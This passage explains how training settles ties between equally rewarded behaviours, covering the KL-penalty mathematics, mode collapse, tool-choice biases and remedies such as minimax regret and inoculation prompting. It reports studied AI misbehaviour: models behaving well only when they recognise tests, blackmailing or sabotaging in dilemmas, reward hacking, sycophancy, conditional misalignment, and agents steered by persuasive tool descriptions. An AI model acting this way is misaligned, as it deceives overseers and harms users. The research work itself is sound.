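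$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy step by step. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the objective. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

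$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

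$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same as before training.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for some code. The reference model writes code that works and is safe with probability 0.06, code that works but lets attackers in with probability 0.02, and code that fails with probability 0.92. The reward is 1 for working code and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.1$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the results are:

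| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{R/\beta}$ | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is safe | 0.06 | 1 | 1,321.6 | 0.75 |
| Works but is unsafe | 0.02 | 1 | 440.5 | 0.25 |
| Fails | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |

Training nearly eliminates code that fails, which makes both kinds of working code more likely. The chance of unsafe code therefore rises from 2 per cent to 25 per cent, although the reward never favoured it over safe code. Safe code is still three times as likely as unsafe code, as it was before training.

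Any split between the two kinds of working code would be optimal without the penalty, but the penalty makes only the three-to-one split optimal, so the reference model breaks the tie. Changing $\beta$ affects how often the model writes code that fails, but not this ratio. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* compares this kind of training to Bayesian inference, where evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. A reward that two answers share likewise leaves their relative odds unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues show that tied answers also keep their ratio when the two models are swapped in the KL divergence.

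Small differences in reward can easily outweigh the reference model's influence. In the coding example, unsafe code would become as likely as safe code if its reward were higher by only $0.1 \times \log 3$, or about 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.001$, as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two actions' probabilities by more than $10^{43}$. A slight but consistent scoring error would then determine which action the model chose, whatever the reference model favoured.

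### Why trained models lose variety

Real training often fails to preserve the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers received the same reward, and any other output received none. The best policy would have kept the original ratio between the two numbers. But in all but one of the runs, which used a range of penalties and random seeds, the model ended up producing only one of them. In most runs this was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

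Sinha and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this collapse. They consider training that simply increases expected reward, with no penalty in the objective. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the current probabilities of two answers, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ minus the model's current average reward. In the coding example, the average reward starts at 0.08, so $a$ is 0.92 for both kinds of working code. The right-hand side is then $0.92 \times (0.06 - 0.02)$, or about 0.037. This is positive, so safe code pulls further ahead, even though unsafe code earns the same reward. By the time the chance of code that fails has dropped to 1 per cent, the chance of safe code is about 97.5 per cent and the chance of unsafe code about 1.5 per cent. The ratio has grown from 3 to about 64.

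This result favours safety only because safe code started out more likely. Collapse turns a moderate tendency into a nearly fixed one, so if the starting probabilities of safe and unsafe code had been swapped, the model would have ended up writing unsafe code 97.5 per cent of the time.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable when training maximises expected reward. Their equation does not show this for training with a penalty, because the penalised objective still has its maximum at the original ratio. But a weak penalty pulls the model back towards that ratio only weakly. Training also uses a limited sample of answers, so an answer that comes up more often by chance gets more reinforcement. These effects probably explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed even with a penalty.

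A model may also be unable to represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated right-or-wrong rewards with very small models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. For all eight randomly generated starting models, nearly every output became valid while variety fell towards zero. A model of the same type could stay closer to the target distribution, but the closest one by one standard measure produced valid outputs only 43 per cent of the time.

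*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because at the optimum every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability. This guarantees little variety, since that probability can be tiny. In the coding example, code that fails keeps a probability of only 0.0005.

### How post-training hardens random choices

The reference model for reinforcement learning has usually already had some post-training, which can itself change how the model picks between equally valued actions. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tracked these changes in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, two model families whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They used 15 tasks in which every valid answer is equally good, such as "Give me a single random digit from 0 to 9". For each task,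 they began the model's reply in 100 ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

Before post-training, the opening words had a large effect: a model strongly favoured the digit 7 with one opening and 1 with another. After training on example answers, the first stage of post-training, the models gave nearly the same mix of answers whatever the opening. This mix closely resembled one that the original model had produced with one of the 100 openings. Later training on preferences and with reinforcement learning mostly made the same favourites even more common. The most common answers in the original mix, which together made up at least 90 per cent of it, rose on average to about 1.4 times the original model's average share in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tulu 3. Choosing a number from 1 to 500 was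 an exception, and Samanta and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly with so many options.

These results suggest that post-training selects a tie-breaking habit already in the base model instead of inventing a new one. However, the researchers identified the matching mix only afterwards, by searching the 100 original mixes for the one closest to the trained model's answers. A fairly close match is less surprising with so many to choose from. Using the same kind of search, they also found a close match for each family among the mixes of the other family's base model. Predicting which habit post-training will select remains an open problem. The tasks were also harmless, so the results don't show whether choices between safe and unsafe answers become fixed in the same way.

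### Choosing between equivalent tools

AI agents often have several tools that can do the same job, such as competing weather services. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models choose among such tools. They assembled ten groups of five equivalent tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. They presented each request five times, rotating the list of tools so that each tool came first once.

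The table shows the percentage of selections that would have to change to make the split even, first between tools and then between list positions. An agent that always chose the same tool or the same position would score 80.

| Model | Between tools | Between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0 | 16.8 |
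| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.0 | 33.6 |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9 | 50.4 |

Position mattered most in groups where no tool was a clear favourite. A tool's description mattered more than its name. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group moved about 34 per cent of Gemini's selections to a different tool. Replacing only the names with random characters had a smaller and less consistent effect.

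Training a model on text about a tool can also make the model prefer that tool. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one tool's details. The model's selection rate for that tool rose from 0.6 per cent to 12.8 per cent, although nothing in the training rewarded selecting it.

### Products, websites and position

Shopping agents show similar habits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products in two rows of four, and varied the products' positions, prices and ratings at random. All three favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to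 select it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a developer can't assume that a tie-breaking habit will carry over to the next version.

Position did not have a strong effect in every experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most of its models chose almost evenly from a randomly ordered list, while people favoured the early positions much more. The number of options may matter. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models favoured early options when the list was long, even when the numbering ran backwards. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined older models' choices between two texts, showing each pair in both orders. In the four sets of tests that recorded the order, position decided about 41 per cent of the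 choices.

The name of a website can also settle a tie. In tests of twelve models, Song and colleagues took pairs of search results that met the same requirements and swapped the websites they appeared to come from. A model chose the same text more often when it carried the name of a site the model favoured. The difference in selection rates ranged from 19.2 to 64.7 percentage points for shopping, 2.5 to 24.1 for hotels and 8.8 to 21.4 for academic papers.

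Some of this may be choosing for a reason instead of picking arbitrarily. When a customer specified a price but the search result omitted it, models sometimes justified selecting a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both results reduced the favoured shop's share by 2.8 to 28.3 points in the five models tested, so the models had partly been acting on a guess about the price.

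A preference that settles ties can also override real differences. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models typically selected the worse one 68 per cent of the time. When the sites were swapped, they did so only 2 per cent of the time. Models made no such mistakes with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios when one was clearly better, perhaps because each option was just two numbers that they could compare directly.

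Predictable habits also give outsiders a way to influence an agent. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and by 23.6 points in the most successful case. Someone offering an unsafe tool could use the same method to get agents to choose it over a safe tool they value equally.

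Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a separate model list the tools that can do the job and then picking one at random. Because the choice is random, a persuasive description gives a tool no advantage over the others on the list. In their tests, 99.6 per cent of the tools the model listed were suitable, and it found 89 per cent of all the suitable ones. But if one of five listed tools is unsafe in a way the model doesn't check, the agent will still use it a fifth of the time.

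## Influencing which solution training finds

A developer who knows what breaks a tie can try to break it differently. Safety-first orderings and hard constraints do this by changing the objective. Developers can also change the training data or the starting model, or train several models and choose among them afterwards. Most of these methods make a safe model more likely but don't guarantee one.

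### Testing several runs and keeping one

A developer can train several models, stress-test each one and release the one that does best. This adds a selection step but leaves training unchanged. It could have distinguished between McCoy's copies of BERT, but it may take many runs. If only one run in ten produces an acceptable model, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one.

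A stress test also removes only the unsafe models it detects. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce unsafe models, and the test catches 18 of them and passes all the safe ones. Then 82 models pass, and a model picked at random from those has a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe. The two remaining unsafe models tie with the 80 safe ones on the test, and a second test that caught the same 18 would not help. Selection supports an every-optimal guarantee only if the tests catch every unsafe model.

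Rare faults are especially hard to catch. A model that misbehaves in 3 cases out of 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 random test cases. Over a million uses, it would misbehave about 3,000 times.

A developer might repeat only the fine-tuning to save computation. In models like those of Chang and colleagues, most of the weaknesses from the pretraining run would then remain.

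A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but had become much better at noticing when it was being evaluated. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The correction was partial, so the true rate may be higher. A model that is always safe and one that is safe only when tested will tie on any test that both can recognise.

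Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes exposes such behaviour, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Developers can choose between training methods in the same way as between runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. A method chosen this way might improve scores only on the benchmarks used to choose it, so the team also tested the best methods on a benchmark kept out of the search, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements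 carried over. This is good evidence that selection can find methods that work beyond the tests used to choose them, although each check covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

### Examples that separate the goals

Developers can change the data so that the competing goals no longer earn the same reward, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun. But a few such examples may create only a tiny gap in reward between the goals. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner, and never finds cheese anywhere else, earns 0.99 on average, only 0.01 less than the best policy. Training that can fall 0.01 short of the optimum may therefore produce this mouse.

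Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, enlarge this margin by changing the objective. The *regret* of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta).$$

*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those levels are. A mouse that goes to the cheese has a regret of 0 in every level, so the margin between them is now 1 instead of 0.01.

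Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than $e$, at least one policy within $e$ of the best average reward pursues the wrong goal. For minimax regret, they prove that *every* policy whose worst-case regret is within $e$ of the minimum also comes within $e$ of the best achievable reward after deployment. The second result holds because a policy that can see which level it is in could play each one perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $e$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $e$ in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

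This is close to an every-optimal guarantee, but it concerns reward rather than safety. Both of the hospital robot's routes have zero regret, so the method doesn't protect an alarm that the reward omits. The proof also assumes that deployment contains only levels that training could have included, and that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the goals. The second assumption fails in the vault example, where human judges reward the wrong answer in exactly those cases.

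Judging policies by their lowest reward in any level, instead of their largest regret, can fail. If walls surround the cheese in one level, every policy earns zero there, so all policies tie on their lowest reward. Regret avoids this because it counts only reward the mouse could have earned.

In practice, a program called an *adversary* searches for levels where the agent has high regret and trains it on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with random sampling in three sets of mazes. When the corner was the wrong goal, random sampling worked only once about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the adversarial methods they tried worked with 1 per cent. The best method edited existing levels and calculated the highest achievable reward exactly. It did well in all three settings at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested, down to one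 in 100,000. With no separating levels to start from, an adversary could still succeed if its edits could create some.

The exact calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic task. A more practical adversary estimates the highest achievable reward from the agent's best score so far. This estimate failed in a maze where the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Training levels usually had plenty of chests and few keys, which encouraged the mouse to collect every key it could find. Levels with few chests would have corrected this habit, but the mouse seldom scored well in them by chance. The estimates for those levels were therefore too low, so the adversary passed over them, and the edited-level method did worse than random sampling.

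### Training models to disagree

The adversary needs a correct reward to find the levels where an agent goes wrong. If designers don't have a correct reward for new situations, they can train several models that all fit the existing data and add a bonus for disagreeing with each other on unlabelled examples. The bonus changes the objective, and a person then selects among the finished models. Rerunning ordinary training with different random seeds may not produce different solutions, since the CoinRun agents learned to go right whatever the seed.

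The model that scored 10 for a coin next to a wall could have fit its training data perfectly by relying on the coin alone or on the wall alone. Given a wall without a coin, a model relying on the coin would score it 0 and one relying on the wall would score it 10, so a person who knows the right answer can choose between them with one label. If each yes-or-no question eliminated half the remaining models, 20 questions would be enough to choose among about a million.

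This works only if the models differ on the feature that matters. Two models could disagree about the colour of the background while both relying on the wall, and no label would then reveal a better option. The person also has to know the right answer, which someone watching the vault through a camera may not. If nobody can choose, the system can stop and ask for help whenever its models disagree. That is safer when at least one of them is right, but the system loses some autonomy, and it gets no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

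### Hiding a concept during training

Researchers can sometimes identify a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. If $h$ is the activity, written as a list of numbers, and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove the concept by replacing $h$ with

$$h - (h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $h\cdot v$ measures how strongly the concept is present. If they do this during fine-tuning, the model can't reduce its errors by relying on the concept. They can restore the concept afterwards. In effect, this changes the data by hiding one feature of every example.

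In the coin example, suppose both weights start at zero and the designer hides the wall's signal. Gradient descent then raises the coin's weight to 10 and leaves the wall's at zero. When the designer restores the signal, the model scores 10 for a coin without a wall and 0 for a wall without a coin, as intended.

But if the wall's weight had started at 1, hiding the signal would have left it at 1, and the finished model would score 3 for the wall alone and 13 for the two together. The method prevents new reliance on a concept but doesn't remove existing reliance. It also improves the odds only against faults that somebody has anticipated, because the designer must know which concept to hide and must hide everything that could stand in for it. If the wall always cast a shadow, for example, the model could learn to rely on the shadow instead.

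### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tried to change how its models behave in situations that their training data do not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI always declined to misbehave. This only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. In the new answers, the AI still declined but more often discussed why. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1 per cent.

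The conduct in the two datasets was the same, so a score based only on conduct would have been the same for both. An AI that never mentions an opportunity to cheat and one that explains why cheating would be wrong both decline to cheat, but their answers give a model different patterns to learn, which can lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

In the most efficient dataset, the AI advised users on their own ethical problems instead of facing dilemmas itself. Its advice was in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Training on this dataset, which was much smaller, also reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. Before training, Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

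Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. The results support this, but rewriting an answer can improve its clarity and judgement as well as its reasons, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings.

Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative. This training reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas but not in a separate automated audit, whereas the advice data improved results in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

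### Changing the starting point

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when safety training did not cover a situation. If so, the starting model broke the tie, much as the reference model does in reinforcement learning. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The team therefore changed the starting point by training models, before the usual fine-tuning, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the models harmless, which is a less demanding test than the arithmetic training that eroded refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

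Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different *model specs*, which are descriptions of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models on the same examples. The models could learn different values from those examples, because the documents had determined how they extended the examples to new cases.

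Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment of such work seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measured failure rate. It is consistent with the advice experiment, where training on cases like the test also generalised poorly. Together, the two accounts suggest that some training generalises surprisingly far, but that developers can't assume training on a new dataset will.

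Better documents and reasons improve the odds of a safe solution, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to guarantee one either. They warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward if training encourages it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Training data sometimes contain behaviour that the developer doesn't want the model to adopt generally. With *inoculation prompting*, the developer changes the context in which the model learns each answer by giving those examples an instruction that asks for the behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

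A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing insecure code after an ordinary request, and a 90 per cent chance when told to write it. If the whole answer counts as a single choice, each training step raises its score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. This factor is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The increase is much smaller with the instruction, so training changes the model's ordinary behaviour less.

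The calculation also suggests that an instruction works better if it produces the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Inoculation Prompting*, so developers can compare instructions without training a model on each. But finding a strong instruction can be hard. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. An instruction that told the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

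In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while instructions mentioning being "evil" worked less well. The misbehaviour could still return when a trained model was told "You write secure code".

Kutasov and colleagues used a related effect in reverse. Adding an instruction to stop at nothing before answers in which the AI behaved well made training reduce misbehaviour more. The same arithmetic may explain this, since a good answer is less likely after a ruthless instruction and training has to change the model more to produce it.

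*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combines inoculated examples with a small clean set that shows only the desired behaviour. This reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the desired behaviour, but the model still misbehaved when explicitly asked. Training could make most of the remaining misbehaviour depend on a password, which limits who can trigger it but doesn't remove it from the model.

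### Misbehaviour confined to certain contexts

A model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a request resembles its harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) after each of three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

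| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

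Adding harmless data rules out a model that misbehaves everywhere, because it would fit those examples badly. A model that misbehaves only when the topic is fish fits all the data, including the poisonous recipes, which an always-safe model would get wrong. The safe model therefore doesn't tie for the best training score, and the developer would do better to remove the harmful examples where possible.

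Following the insecure code with training on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41 per cent with the code format, still about ten times the rate without that format.

Inoculation could make the unwanted behaviour more common under some prompts than it was without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers in that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This almost eliminated the behaviour in most of them when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when it was present. Telling the models *never* to adopt an unexpected character could also bring the behaviour back. With an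 instruction to be funny when roleplaying, the rate was zero for some seeds and 90 per cent for others.

Training a model on answers it had written itself reduced the problem in some cases. Researchers gave GPT-4.1 inoculated training on false trivia answers. Under the original instruction, it then gave misaligned replies to 11.6 per cent of general questions if it had written the training answers itself, and to 21.6 per cent if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped but did not eliminate the problem. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful, because they reduce misbehaviour in ordinary contexts. Developers also need to test for the cues in their training data, and will miss any they do not know about.

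### Making a model agree with itself

*Consistency training* trains a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases a question, changes the format or asks again. Developers like it because the model can produce its own training examples, so people don't have to label the right answers. Most versions change the data and some add a penalty for inconsistency to the objective, but neither method distinguishes the model's safe habits from its unsafe ones.

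*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of consistency training on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 72 per cent of runs and *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system, in 63 per cent. But it reduced *sycophancy*, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer, in only 25 per cent of runs, and usually made it worse. One method that penalised differences in internal activity cut reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 18.8.

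Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are already stable. Their sycophantic models nearly always agreed and gave praise in the same way, while their reward-hacking models used varied tricks. Making answers more alike could therefore disrupt the tricks but reinforce the sycophancy.

Some methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. In their experiments, the share of bad answers usually changed little with the score, so selection could not explain most of the effects. Training on one unselected answer per question reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment without increasing sycophancy. Selecting or revising answers seems to have caused the increase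 in sycophancy.

The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but hardly changed it in the versions that had already learned to follow instructions. This suggests that stable faults should be corrected before consistency training begins, although the researchers induced all the faults artificially, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently. Consistency training also often affected behaviours other than the one under study. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs.
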